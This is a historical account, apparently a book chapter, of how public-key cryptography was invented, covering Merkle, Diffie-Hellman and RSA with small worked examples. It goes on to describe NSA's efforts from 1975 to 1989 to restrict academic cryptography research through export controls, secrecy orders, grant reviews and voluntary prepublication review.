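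The journal's referee, whom the editor described as an experienced cryptography expert, wrote that the paper was "not in the main stream of present cryptography thinking". He added that experience showed it was extremely dangerous to send information about keys unencrypted. Ellis had answered that objection five years earlier, in a report the referee presumably couldn't read.

The editor, Susan Graham, had also read the paper, and she made a better objection in her rejection letter of 22 October (Graham, 1975). An enemy with enough money could set many codebreakers to work in parallel, each on a different puzzle. With a million machines as fast as Bob's, the enemy would finish about as soon as Bob did. Graham was also bothered that Merkle cited no earlier work, and she asked whether anyone else had investigated this approach and, if they had rejected it, why. GCHQ had been investigating the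 general problem since 1969 and had two solutions, but nobody in Berkeley could have told her that.

Merkle kept revising his paper, which grew from five pages to 43 by April 1976. A later referee found it incomprehensible, and the last one thought the idea was so simple that Merkle must make the paper much shorter. It was published in April 1978. Merkle could have submitted it to another journal, but he wanted to keep the original submission date, which he expected the journal to print.

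So the open community was no quicker than the closed one to accept that the old rule about keys was wrong. Ellis's colleagues had also called his idea crazy, but GCHQ had its mathematicians and engineers study it for three years, while Merkle worked alone. Merkle's advantage was that he could show his idea to anyone, and eventually he showed it to someone who knew of others with the same interest.

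### Two problems with one answer

Those people were Diffie and Hellman, who by the spring of 1975 were working together in Stanford's electrical engineering department. Diffie was thinking about how people who had never met could agree on a key, and how to sign a message that consists only of digits. A handwritten signature is useful because it is hard to copy, but anyone can copy digits perfectly.

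Ordinary ciphers already gave some protection against forgery. If Alice and Bob share a key and a message from Alice deciphers into sense, Bob can be fairly sure that she sent it. But Bob could have written the message himself with the same key, so he can't use it to prove to anyone else that she sent it. Diffie and Hellman gave the example of disputes between a stockbroker and a client, which a cipher with a shared key can't settle. The broker might forge the client's orders to cover up his own trading, or the client might give an order, lose money and then deny having given it.

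Diffie found the answer by combining two existing techniques that had opposite weaknesses. The first came from Horst Feistel's Air Force group, which wanted to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. A radar sends a random number, the aircraft enciphers it with a secret key, and the radar checks the result. Recording the exchange doesn't help an enemy, because the radar never repeats a number. But the radar has to hold the key too, so an enemy who captures a radar can impersonate the aircraft.

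The second was the protection of passwords with one-way functions. The computer stores no passwords for a thief to steal, but an eavesdropper who intercepts one can reuse it.

To resist both attacks, the checker would have to ask questions that it couldn't answer but whose answers it could check. Diffie saw that a one-way function with a trapdoor would make this possible. The checker picks a random number and asks which input to the function would produce it. Only someone who knows the trapdoor can work backwards to the input, but anyone can run the function forwards to check the answer. If a message replaces the random number, the answer is a signature on that message.

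Diffie soon realised that the same kind of function would also solve the problem of keys, because strangers could encipher messages with it. He dates this realisation to May 1975, when he did not yet have such a function.

Diffie and Hellman were looking for signatures partly because they had a commercial network in mind. In an army, the sender and receiver are on the same side against an outside enemy. On a commercial network, as they pointed out in early 1976, users keep changing their allegiances. Two firms may want to keep a secret from a third today and do business with it tomorrow, and each may later need to prove to a court what the other agreed to. Commerce can't be the whole explanation, because one of Diffie's two ingredients was a military system with a military weakness. But Merkle's experience also suggests that the starting problem mattered. He had begun with keys alone, as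 Ellis had, and took up signatures only after reading about them in Diffie and Hellman's work. He said it was then "transparently obvious" how to produce them with puzzles.

The four GCHQ reports never mention signatures, and Ellis's history of the work, written after signatures had become well known, mentions them only in the title of the MIT paper it cites. Someone at GCHQ may still have thought of them, since the agency chose what to release and did so in stages. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that in 2016, almost two decades after the first release, the agency's director published two of Ellis's 1970 papers, one on digital and one on analogue encryption, to accompany a speech at MIT.

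### From a problem to a method

Diffie and Hellman expected a trapdoor function to be hard to find, so they first worked out what people could do with one. In December 1975 they wrote "Multi-User Cryptographic Techniques" and sent copies around before publication. One went to Peter Blatman, a graduate student at Berkeley who knew Merkle. On 7 February 1976 Merkle wrote to Hellman that he had got hold of the paper three days earlier, and enclosed his own paper. He said the people he talked to either didn't understand the problem or thought it was impossible to solve. His puzzles showed that it could be solved, and he hoped for a better solution.

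Drafts from that month show that Diffie and Hellman still had neither a working public-key system nor a proof that one could exist. One idea was to encipher a message of n bits by multiplying it by an n × n table of bits, which takes about n² steps, and to decipher it with the inverse table. But anyone can calculate the inverse in about n³ steps, so an eavesdropper has only n times as much work as the users. To give him a million times as much, they would need messages a million bits long.

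A more promising idea was to start with a circuit of 100 parallel wires, pick four at random, and insert a small circuit that scrambled them reversibly. After about a thousand such insertions, the designer would shuffle the parts on the diagram so that nobody else could see which belonged together. The designer would still know the order and could build the reverse circuit. This resembles Merkle's "Method 2", and like Merkle, they could not show that it was safe.

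Diffie and Hellman did have a partial solution for signatures, which came from Leslie Lamport of Massachusetts Computer Associates and needed no trapdoor. For each bit of a future message, the sender makes up two secret random numbers, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. He puts them all through a one-way function and gives the results to the receiver in advance. To sign a message, he reveals the secret number that matches each bit. For 101, he reveals the first bit's number for 1, the second's for 0 and the third's for 1. The receiver can check these against the results he already has. He can't change the message to 111, because he would need the second bit's number for 1. But each set of numbers could sign only one message, and the signature was about a hundred times as long as the message. For long messages, they suggested condensing the text to about 50 bits with another one-way function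 and signing those.

They were much less worried than Williamson about the lack of security proofs. They wrongly expected proofs for practical ciphers before the end of the century.

Meanwhile Diffie and Hellman were collecting one-way functions. John Gill, a colleague in their department, suggested raising numbers to a power modulo another number. Donald Knuth, a Stanford computer scientist, suggested multiplying two primes. Diffie had picked out the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Early one morning in May 1976, Hellman saw how to use Gill's suggestion to let two people agree on a key, and rang Diffie to explain. Williamson already had the same key exchange. Diffie felt that he had been close to the idea for some time.

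The paper Diffie and Hellman had written for the June conference in New York described the problem but gave no working method. Diffie says they hurried to add the key exchange to the presentation, but according to Merkle the paper "did a belly flop" anyway.

"New Directions in Cryptography" followed in November 1976, in the *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*. Diffie and Hellman called for systems that would reduce the need for secure channels to carry keys and would "supply the equivalent of a written signature" (quoted in Living Internet's *Public Key Cryptography (PKC) History*). They now had a method for each of the two problems, but no trapdoor function that would solve both. One reviewer, J. S. Joel, summarized their techniques and added that he was "unconvinced" (his notice is preserved on a web page called *Some Quotes*). Others were more enthusiastic. Merkle thinks this paper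 finally made people understand the idea, including, he suspects, his own last referee.

Merkle spent a summer working with Diffie and Hellman, and later in 1976 he began to build a trapdoor into the knapsack problem, which is to find the numbers in a list that add up to a given total. Some lists make the problem easy. In the list 2, 3, 7, 15, each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, so a total of 18 must include the 15, which leaves 3. Merkle disguised such a list by multiplying each number and taking remainders. Multiplying by 10 with modulus 31 turns the list into 20, 30, 8, 26. A sender who wants to send the bits 0101 adds the second and fourth numbers and sends 56. The receiver multiplies 56 by 28, which undoes the multiplication by 10, and takes the remainder to get 18, the sum of the second and fourth numbers in the original list. Ellis wrote that nobody in the closed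 community had anticipated this kind of scheme, but that such schemes turned out to be weak.

### RSA

Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, in *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design*, credit Diffie and Hellman with introducing cryptography based on trapdoor functions. At MIT, Rivest, Adi Shamir and Adleman found a practical trapdoor function that lasted, now called RSA after their initials. They described it in a technical memo dated 4 April 1977. Its title puts signatures first: "A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-key Cryptosystems".

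Like Cocks's scheme, RSA starts with two secret primes, P and Q, and their product N. The user picks an exponent e that has no factor in common with (P − 1)(Q − 1), and uses Euclid's algorithm to find a second exponent d for which de is 1 more than a multiple of (P − 1)(Q − 1). He publishes N and e and keeps d secret. Anyone can encrypt a message M to him as C = Mᵉ mod N, and he recovers M as Cᵈ mod N.

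With the primes from the earlier example, P = 7 and Q = 11, so N = 77 and (P − 1)(Q − 1) = 60. Let e = 7. Then d = 43, because 7 × 43 = 301 = 5 × 60 + 1. If the message is 2, the sender computes 2⁷ = 128, subtracts 77 and sends 51. The receiver needs 51⁴³ mod 77, and repeated squaring gives

51² = 60, 51⁴ = 58, 51⁸ = 53, 51¹⁶ = 37, 51³² = 60.

Since 43 = 32 + 8 + 2 + 1, he multiplies 60 × 53 × 60 × 51, divides by 77 and gets a remainder of 2.

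This works for the same reason as Cocks's scheme. The two steps together raise the message to the power 301, which is 1 more than a multiple of both 6 and 10, so the result agrees with the original message mod 7 and mod 11, and therefore mod 77. (A message that is itself a multiple of 7 or 11 causes no trouble, because its remainder for that prime is 0 throughout.)

An eavesdropper who learned that (P − 1)(Q − 1) is 60 could find d as easily as the owner did, but he could also factor N. Multiplying out the brackets shows that P + Q = N − 60 + 1 = 18, and the only two numbers that add up to 18 and multiply to 77 are 7 and 11. Working out the 60 from N is therefore no easier than factoring N. This leaves open whether someone could read messages without finding the 60 or the factors.

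To sign a message, the owner uses the exponents in the opposite order. If the message is 2, he computes 2⁴³ mod 77, which is 30, and sends both numbers. Anyone can look up his public exponent and check that 30⁷ mod 77 = 2. To forge a signature on a message of his choosing, someone else would have to find the number whose seventh power mod 77 is that message, which is the same problem an eavesdropper faces. Signing doesn't hide the message. If the owner also wants secrecy, he can encipher the signed message with the receiver's public key.

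Cocks's scheme is the case in which e = N. In the example, e would be 77 and d would be 53, because 77 × 53 = 4,081 = 68 × 60 + 1. Ellis called the differences between the two schemes superficial. He saw some practical merit in the MIT version, because it uses the same process to encipher and decipher, and a small e simplifies the sender's calculation. Cocks's method deciphers with P and Q separately, which is quicker, and RSA users later adopted the same shortcut.

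Cocks's scheme could also have produced signatures without any changes. His receiver could have signed the message 2 as 2⁵³ mod 77 = 74, and anyone with the number 77 could have checked the signature by calculating 74⁷⁷ mod 77 and getting 2. CESG had had the necessary mathematics on file since November 1973 but, as far as the released papers show, had no reason to want signatures.

RSA became public much faster than Merkle's puzzles had. A column in *Scientific American* described the system in August 1977, before any journal had printed the paper, and the inventors offered a copy of their report to anyone who sent a stamped, self-addressed envelope to MIT. They received 7,000 requests, according to Steven Levy's book *Crypto*, cited by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in *Stanford* magazine. The paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in February 1978, two months before Merkle's appeared in the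 same journal. That May, an MIT undergraduate, Loren Kohnfelder, completed a bachelor's thesis, *Towards a Practical Public-key Cryptosystem* (1978), which surveyed several competing systems that already existed.

### What GCHQ and NSA made of it

The closed community could read everything the open one published, and it began to react within weeks of the June 1976 conference. Bomgardner draws on internal papers to describe the reactions in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for NSA's Center for Cryptologic History. In July, Ellis confirmed in a classified paper that what Diffie and Hellman had proposed was possible, but judged that they had little idea how to do it. Andrew Arenth, who worked on communications security at NSA, reviewed the matter in a memorandum of 15 October 1976 with the subject line "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret". By then he knew of "New Directions", which Diffie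 and Hellman had circulated before the journal published it. According to Bomgardner, Arenth wrote that Ellis had been premature and wrong, because Diffie and Hellman found a method about a month after Ellis's paper.

Diffie's dates make Ellis's misjudgement worse. Hellman had found the key exchange in May, so he and Diffie already had a method when Ellis wrote about them. Ellis seems to have relied on the printed conference paper, which was out of date before the conference opened. He was right in a narrower sense, though. Diffie and Hellman had asked for a public process for enciphering and a secret one for deciphering, and the key exchange doesn't provide such a pair. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman provided one the following spring. Ellis's mistake was to treat such a pair as the only thing worth watching for, even though Williamson had shown him that two people could agree on a key without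 it.

Arenth concluded that non-secret encryption was "a 'SECRET' no longer". His memorandum traces the method based on logarithms to a top-secret paper that Williamson wrote in 1974, so at least part of NSA knew about the British work by October 1976. NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not used classified material, but according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, it still "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified". Its staff could do little about a result that outsiders had found independently and already sent to colleagues, though one NSA employee soon made threats.

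NSA also missed a chance to stop RSA. The National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, let NSA review grant applications that touched on cryptography. NSA approved Rivest's application for the grant that funded RSA. According to the same internal history, the application was worded so generally that the agency "did not spot the threat". A more alert reviewer might have missed it too, since Rivest may not have known when he applied what he would find.

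Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, described the damage in the agency's classified technical journal in the winter of 1979. He thought public-key systems might be more secure than many commercial devices and so make foreign messages harder to read. But he was most certain that NSA would slowly lose its technical advantage because of "the growing awareness and education of the world at large". Other people would discover and spread ideas that had once been known, "as we suppose", only to the agency and its allies.

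Kibler's first fear came true more slowly than NSA expected. Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director in the summer of 1977, told Corrigan-Gibbs that less foreign traffic was encrypted than NSA had projected, because hardly anyone outside governments wanted to buy the equipment. The second fear was already coming true when Kibler wrote. Five years earlier Merkle had been unable to interest his teacher in the problem, but by 1979 thousands of people had written to MIT for the solution.

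## NSA's first attempts at control, 1975 to 1980

NSA could have its own staff prosecuted for revealing secrets, but the researchers at Stanford and MIT had worked out their results without access to secret information. So between 1975 and 1980, NSA officials looked to laws on arms exports, patents and research grants for power over outsiders. The House Committee on Government Operations documented these attempts in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), using letters, internal memos and testimony. Admiral Bobby Inman, NSA's director from July 1977, admitted in a January 1979 speech that the government's legal means of controlling such work were "sparse".

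### Papers as arms exports

On the day Inman took over, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published "New Directions in Cryptography". Meyer pointed out that the International Traffic in Arms Regulations covered cryptology and that the IEEE had been "publishing and exporting" articles about it. He listed the issues that contained Hellman's articles without naming Hellman. He also didn't mention his employer, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

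Meyer had a point about the regulations. The State Department's Munitions List included cipher machines and speech scramblers as well as weapons. Exporters needed a licence for anything on the list and for unpublished technical information about it. Mailing such information abroad counted as exporting it, and so did telling it to a foreigner at a meeting in the United States. Published information was exempt, but a contractor advising the Commerce Department noticed that the exemption was circular, because a paper needed no licence once it was in print, but printing it might itself be an unlicensed export.

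Hellman's group was due to speak at an IEEE symposium at Cornell University that October, so he asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether they could be prosecuted. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, Hellman explained that he had already tried to stay out of NSA's way, but its staff wouldn't tell him which subjects to avoid. Schwartz answered three days before the symposium that neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to prevent anyone from publishing unclassified work on cryptography. However, a prosecutor might treat a public talk as an export under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Schwartz wasn't sure that such a case would survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment, and he concluded that they could go on publishing. Hellman remembers him adding that Stanford would defend them in court but couldn't pay their fines or go to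 jail for them.

Two of Hellman's students, Merkle and Steve Pohlig, would normally have presented their own work. Schwartz advised against it because Stanford might find it harder to justify paying the legal bills of people it didn't employ, and because a long court case would hurt a young researcher more than a tenured professor. The students wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October 1977 Hellman read the papers while Merkle and Pohlig stood on the stage with him, and the session passed without incident.

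The Senate's intelligence committee investigated and reported in April 1978 that Meyer had written only as a member of the IEEE, without prompting from any NSA official. Outsiders couldn't check this, because the committee published only a four-page summary of a classified study. Even if Meyer acted alone, the people he threatened couldn't have known that, and his letter kept two students from presenting their own papers.

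In May 1978 an assistant attorney general, John Harmon, sent the president's science adviser a legal opinion on the regulations. He thought they were unconstitutional to the extent that they required private researchers to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. He thought prepublication review, in which researchers show a paper to an agency before publishing it, might be lawful with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Later that year, in a case about missile parts, a federal appeals court rejected a First Amendment challenge to the regulations but read them as covering only information closely related to specific items on the Munitions List. Harmon's office replied that the ruling didn't settle the question of cryptographic ideas. Inman sided with the court. He told a House subcommittee that each side had used its lawyers to back a view it already held.

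The Justice Department never published Harmon's opinion, but the subcommittee did in February 1980. For almost two years before that, researchers had kept wondering whether they were breaking the law, even though the government's lawyers largely agreed with Hellman's lawyers.

That same month the State Department clarified the regulations. Researchers needed no approval to publish in the United States, and basic theory was exempt. But the department still claimed control over algorithms "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application", and over disclosing them to foreigners at conferences. On a literal reading, an American could publish a new cipher in a journal available abroad, but might need a licence to explain it to a foreign colleague. The House Committee on Government Operations thought this clarified little. By September the department had issued no licences that year for cryptographic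 information, so the rules seem to have had little practical effect on papers, although they still applied to equipment.

### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave NSA a clearer power. Patent examiners set aside applications in fields the defence agencies had listed, and the agencies reviewed them. If the head of an agency thought disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office had to issue a secrecy order, which forbade the applicant to disclose the invention. Anyone who disobeyed risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. In fiscal year 1979, the office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 orders. Only 43 of the orders covered applications that didn't already carry security markings.

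In April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on his cipher device. He first heard about it by telephone, while several students waiting to see him couldn't help overhearing. The order required him to name the people he had sent his technical report to, but his department might have given copies to anyone who asked. He worried that he would have to prove he hadn't leaked it. The university's chancellor wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had supported the research, and newspapers across the country picked up the story. The Patent Office withdrew the order in June.

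Inman called the order a bureaucratic error. A middle manager at NSA had requested it even though the material was already in print, and nobody above him had checked. Inman set up a board of senior staff to approve any future request.

Inman also defended the other secrecy order of that April, which covered a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios by Carl Nicolai and his partners. Senior staff disagreed about whether the device was a threat, and Inman decided that in doubtful cases "we should err on the side of national security". He said that they had reviewed the case under the new procedure, but he created that procedure because of publicity that came after NSA obtained the order, so he was presumably describing a decision to keep the order. Nicolai publicly accused NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978, and the inventors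 got their patent in February 1980. Inman remarked that NSA had greatly helped their marketing, since customers would assume that anything it wanted to suppress must be good.

The act had a large gap, because it applied only to people who sought a patent and hadn't yet disclosed their invention. Inman said that if Davida had published in a journal instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". By 1980, NSA had only seven orders in force, and none covered the new work from the universities. Six covered inventions from the 1930s, four of them William Friedman's. The seventh dated from 1967.

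### Research money

In June 1975 a researcher with a National Science Foundation grant, who also worked with NSA, told Fred Weingarten, an official at the foundation, that only NSA could legally fund cryptography research. Weingarten held up new grants in the field while he checked. The foundation's lawyers replied within a week that they could find no such law, and that NSA's lawyers didn't know of one either.

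On 20 April 1977 two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, visited Weingarten and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency "control" over all cryptographic work. Weingarten answered that he had looked into this two years earlier. One of the visitors then said that they would have to get a law passed. Weingarten agreed to send them cryptography proposals for technical review, but he refused to accept secret verdicts such as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why".

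Three weeks later Corry thanked the foundation for agreeing to consider "the security implications of grant applications". John Pasta, who headed the division, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this. He told Corry that NSA's comments would go into the file like any other review, and that applicants could ask for copies. This made it hard for NSA to object to a project, because it would have had to give reasons the applicant could read.

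The grant that funded RSA illustrates another weakness of reviewing proposals. NSA approved Rivest's vaguely worded application. It must have done so under some earlier arrangement, because the MIT memo describing RSA is dated 16 days before the April meeting. Corry's letter suggests there was one, since he promised to be "more responsive than has perhaps been the case in the past". He also wrote, five weeks after the date of the RSA memo, that he understood how hard it was to tell where research in higher mathematics might lead.

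In September 1978 the foundation's director, Richard Atkinson, suggested that NSA sponsor a small programme of unclassified university research, worth perhaps $2 million to $3 million a year. Government agencies with practical missions often paid for basic research in their fields, and the Carter administration was encouraging them to do more. Inman called the idea "most attractive", but described it as a proposal that NSA take over much of the foundation's work in the area, which was not quite what Atkinson had suggested.

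On 14 August 1980, the foundation telephoned Adleman to say that it wouldn't fund parts of his latest proposal. When he asked why, he was told it was an "interagency matter". The next day Inman rang to offer him NSA's money instead. Adleman said he wouldn't take it "in the present climate". He wondered whether NSA would cut off his funds if he refused to let it classify his results, and he thought he would have no way to appeal.

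Inman had also picked out one of Rivest's proposals, but Rivest had applied for renewal a year early and was still waiting to hear from NSA. Rivest was alarmed on Adleman's behalf because Adleman's research concerned what makes any calculation hard or easy, and if that counted as cryptography, much of basic computer science might too.

Adleman eventually got his money from the foundation, and in December the House Committee on Government Operations urged it to reject any role for NSA on national security grounds. Inman had more success with the Office of Naval Research, another source of university funding. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, he got the office to commit to coordinating its grants with NSA. Funding agencies often don't have to explain why they turn a proposal down, so outsiders can't tell whether this stopped any research.

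### Requests without reasons

NSA could also ask people not to publish. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician and co-founder of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House subcommittee in March 1980 that the agency had kept three articles out of it in three years.

The first paper explained how to break the M-209, an obsolete cipher machine. Robert Morris of Bell Labs withdrew it after the journal accepted it, evidently because people from NSA had visited him. Scientists at Sandia Laboratories offered the second, on a kind of prime number connected with RSA, but withdrew the offer after someone pressured their superiors. The third was Deavours's own 100-page study of how Polish codebreakers solved the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He sent it to NSA in case it contained anything harmful, and asked for an answer in about two weeks. About three months later, someone called and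 asked him not to publish it because "it would hurt us". Deavours was willing to hold it back, but he "wanted a decent reason".

These are one editor's recollections, and he seems to have inferred the visit to Morris. But they suggest that a quiet request could stop a paper when the export rules could not, at least if the author was patriotic or had a cautious employer. Two of the three articles were about machines that nobody had reason to use anymore. The House Committee on Government Operations warned NSA that if it treated every paper as dangerous, it would exhaust the goodwill of authors who had come to it voluntarily.

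### Inman's three options

Inman asked an internal panel how to deal with public cryptography. According to NSA's history, as quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the panel gave him three options:

- do nothing;
- seek a new law;
- try other means, such as voluntary cooperation from companies and universities.

The panel thought the damage was already serious enough to require action, and Inman first sought a law. His model was the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who thought of it has never worked for the government. The House Committee on Government Operations found no basis in existing law for treating private ideas about cryptography this way.

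According to NSA's history, the bill was "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions, and the Carter administration wanted to loosen Pentagon control over anything that might affect individual rights and academic freedom. Hellman doubted that a law would have worked anyway, because researchers would "give 100 talks" about a result before submitting it to a journal.

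Inman seems to have accepted this by March 1980, when he told the House subcommittee that policing ideas would be extraordinarily difficult and that no system would work unless the researchers agreed to it. That left the third option, voluntary prepublication review, which he was already discussing with a group of academics.

### Inman's case and Hellman's

Inman also argued his case in public, which no NSA director had done before. He gave *Science* an interview in October 1978 and made his speech the following January. He saw two dangers in unrestricted publication. American academics might rediscover methods that NSA was using to break foreign ciphers, and foreign governments would then fix the weaknesses. The academics might also publish principles that NSA used in its own cipher equipment, which would help other countries attack it.

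His proposed remedy was much milder than Meyer's letter. He wanted any restriction to cover only a small core of critical information, and he thought the government should have to justify it before a judge, perhaps in a special court that could handle secrets. He also proposed compensating anyone who lost money as a result.

NSA had a lot to lose. *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008), published by the National Security Archive, a private research group, includes parts of a formerly top-secret history by NSA's Thomas Johnson, probably the one that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes. Johnson wrote that in the late 1970s cryptology "was yielding the best information that it had produced since World War II". In the accompanying commentary, the intelligence historian Matthew Aid explains that the Soviet Union changed its ciphers in 1948 and that NSA needed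 almost thirty years to break its high-level systems again. NSA had only just recovered from that change, so it had good reason to fear another. But Johnson's assessment suggests that the academics hadn't yet done NSA much harm.

Inman told the subcommittee that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which publication had caused the country to lose vital information, but that he couldn't describe them in an open hearing. The public therefore couldn't judge the danger. The House Committee on Government Operations responded by recounting an episode from 1971, when the government went to court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Officials brought the judge a sealed message from NSA's director at the time. It contained a decoded North Vietnamese order, and they said that publishing it would lead to American deaths.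 A reporter in the room found the same text in a volume of 1968 Senate hearings that the government had printed. The episode doesn't show that Inman was wrong in 1980, but it helps explain why people wanted evidence.

Inman also told the subcommittee that none of the academics' ideas so far was new to the government or its "collaborators". The committee replied that nobody outside could check this. Inman was right about key exchange and RSA, which GCHQ had found first, but wrong about Merkle's knapsacks if Ellis's later account is correct. He said NSA's staff worried most about what the same bright people might discover in the next ten years.

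Hellman argued the opposite in his 1977 memo to Schwartz and in a draft paper of March 1980. He granted that secrecy about cryptography had been enormously useful in the Second World War. But he argued that businesses now relied on computers that exchanged information over lines anyone might tap, so weak civilian cryptography itself threatened national security. He said that only third-world countries still lacked secure equipment, and even they were improving. In his view, the United States had the most to lose from weak encryption and the least to gain, because it used computers more than any other country, while the Soviet Union was in the reverse position.

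Hellman argued that NSA would lose little, citing David Kahn's estimate that it could read only 4 percent of the messages it intercepted. This argument was weak because Kahn was an outsider, his figure was several years old, and that 4 percent could include the most valuable messages. Johnson's history suggests that NSA was reading many important messages. Hellman's point about computers was stronger, because anyone could see how much American business was coming to depend on them.

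When Inman arrived at NSA, he couldn't see why young academics cared about encryption. Apart from governments, he recalled, its only early buyers were drug dealers. He went to California to ask the academics, and they told him about the growing number of commercial computer systems that needed protection, a problem NSA hadn't been paying attention to.

By 2014 Inman had moved much closer to Hellman's view. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that the consequences for national security had been less dramatic than he had feared, because so few people had bought encryption. If he could choose again, he would ask how soon the researchers could produce systems to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's. He cited the theft of F-35 fighter jet designs as an example of the harm that poor security outside government could do. But the weak demand for encryption also meant that the new cryptography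 did little at first for the businesses Hellman wanted to protect.

Hellman has regrets too, though not about publishing. During the arguments over his papers and over DES, the government's cipher for civilian use, he thought he should "forget about what's right" and go ahead, because he would never have more of an impact on society. That thought still troubles him. He recognised its danger only when he saw a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists tried to explain why they had kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat. He thought they had decided what they wanted to do and then found reasons for it. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would still have done most of what he did, "but it could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

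## Voluntary prepublication review, 1980 to 1989

By March 1980 Inman had accepted that NSA could not control ideas without the researchers' agreement. At his request the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for terms both sides could accept, with funding from the National Science Foundation. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes a group of nine: university administrators, NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. One of the computer scientists was George Davida, whose cipher device had been under a secrecy order for two months in 1978.

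The group neither sought nor obtained security clearances for its members. NSA could have shown cleared members the cases of damage that Inman wouldn't describe in public, but those members couldn't have told their colleagues what had convinced them. The group at first refused to treat national security as a limit on its options, but it eventually accepted, as a working hypothesis, that the agency needed some restraint on publication.

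In 1980 a House committee complained that the academics were accepting on faith a danger nobody had named. It also found that by mid-September nobody had given them the Justice Department's opinion on the export rules. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that NSA did tell the group about the opinion at some point during its meetings.

### Why the group rejected compulsory review

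The group first considered a system, backed by NSA, that would require authors to submit every paper on cryptography, as NSA defined it, before publication. The agency also showed the group an outline for a law. Pierce describes two versions, one based on review before publication and the other on criminal penalties afterwards. Both covered anything "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security", and both made it a crime to publish such work without a licence from NSA. Pierce thought these proposals would have covered far more than the small core Inman had described in public.

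According to Wallerstein, the group rejected compulsory review because its members felt they had not been able to assess the need for secrecy and thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary arrangement. The decision not to seek clearances therefore worked against NSA, which was asking for a severe restriction from people who hadn't seen the evidence for it.

NSA also said it preferred a voluntary agreement, but made clear that it might still ask Congress for a law, citing the export and patent secrecy acts as precedents. Landau objected in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that neither act covered publishing non-government research within the United States. The academics could not be sure how serious the threat was. Inman's earlier bill had made no progress, but they were negotiating with an agency that had recently obtained two secrecy orders against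 private inventors.

### How the review worked

On 5 January 1981 the group approved a two-year trial:

1. NSA decides which areas of research it wants to see, after consulting the technical societies, and invites authors to send in their papers.
2. An author who is willing sends the manuscript to NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. NSA returns it promptly. If it wants changes, deletions or a delay, it gives its reasons "to the extent feasible".
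4. If the author disagrees, a committee of five can review the paper. NSA's director appoints two of its members and the President's science adviser appoints three.
5. The author and the journal decide what to publish. They can ignore NSA, and they need not have sent it the paper at all.

The obligation to explain improved on the unexplained requests of the late 1970s, but the phrase "to the extent feasible" exempted the cases in which an author would most want an explanation. If a paper described a weakness in a cipher that a foreign government used, NSA could hardly give that as its reason.

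The committee was supposed to deal with this problem. Its members would have high-level clearances, so NSA could show them what it couldn't show the author. According to Wallerstein, an author who disagreed with NSA would ask for the committee's view, while Landau says NSA would consult the committee before trying to delete anything or stop a paper. Either way, NSA did not have to accept the committee's opinion, and it kept whatever powers it had under the patent and export laws.

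### Davida's dissent

Davida was the only member to vote against the scheme, and he wrote a minority report opposing any restraint. He thought it would be hard to separate basic research from knowledge that people could apply directly to real cipher systems. The group had left that distinction to NSA, and the dispute over Adleman's grant had already shown how hard it was to make.

Davida also expected a voluntary system to lead to a compulsory one, and he feared that NSA would use the group's report as evidence that the government needed controls. He questioned whether NSA's attempt to control publication was legal, and quoted the Justice Department's opinion. He predicted that withholding results would harm the direction and quality of research. He wrote that if NSA was worried about outsiders catching up, it should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

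Like Hellman, he thought that weak civilian encryption was the greater danger. Landau gives the example of the Soviet Union, which bought record amounts of American grain in 1972 and 1973 with the help of information from tapped calls to and from the Department of Agriculture. Long-distance calls travelled by microwave without encryption, so the Soviets could listen in without breaking a code.

The majority's scheme met some of these objections. Nobody had to take part, the trial had a fixed length, and an author could appeal to people, most of whom NSA had not chosen. The scheme did not address the fear of a precedent, but Davida proved too pessimistic about this, since Congress never made the review compulsory.

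He had support at the time, though. In July 1981 a panel of mathematicians and computer scientists advising the National Science Foundation called the scheme "unnecessary, unprecedented, and likely to cause damage" to American research. The panel saw no more danger in cryptography than in many other areas of basic science. It thought the subject stood apart because a single government agency had controlled it for nearly thirty years.

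The professional societies were lukewarm about voluntary review. The American Mathematical Society agreed to publicise the NSA's requests without endorsing them. The Association for Computing Machinery encouraged authors to send their papers to the agency but didn't ask whether they had.

### Two papers out of 46

Wallerstein wrote in 1982 that NSA had handled about 46 papers under the new procedure. NSA thought two of them had implications for national security, and in both cases everyone was satisfied with the outcome. Landau, writing about two years after the vote, reports 35 papers and says NSA suggested "minor changes" in two. Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, reports 25 papers, none of which had caused trouble.

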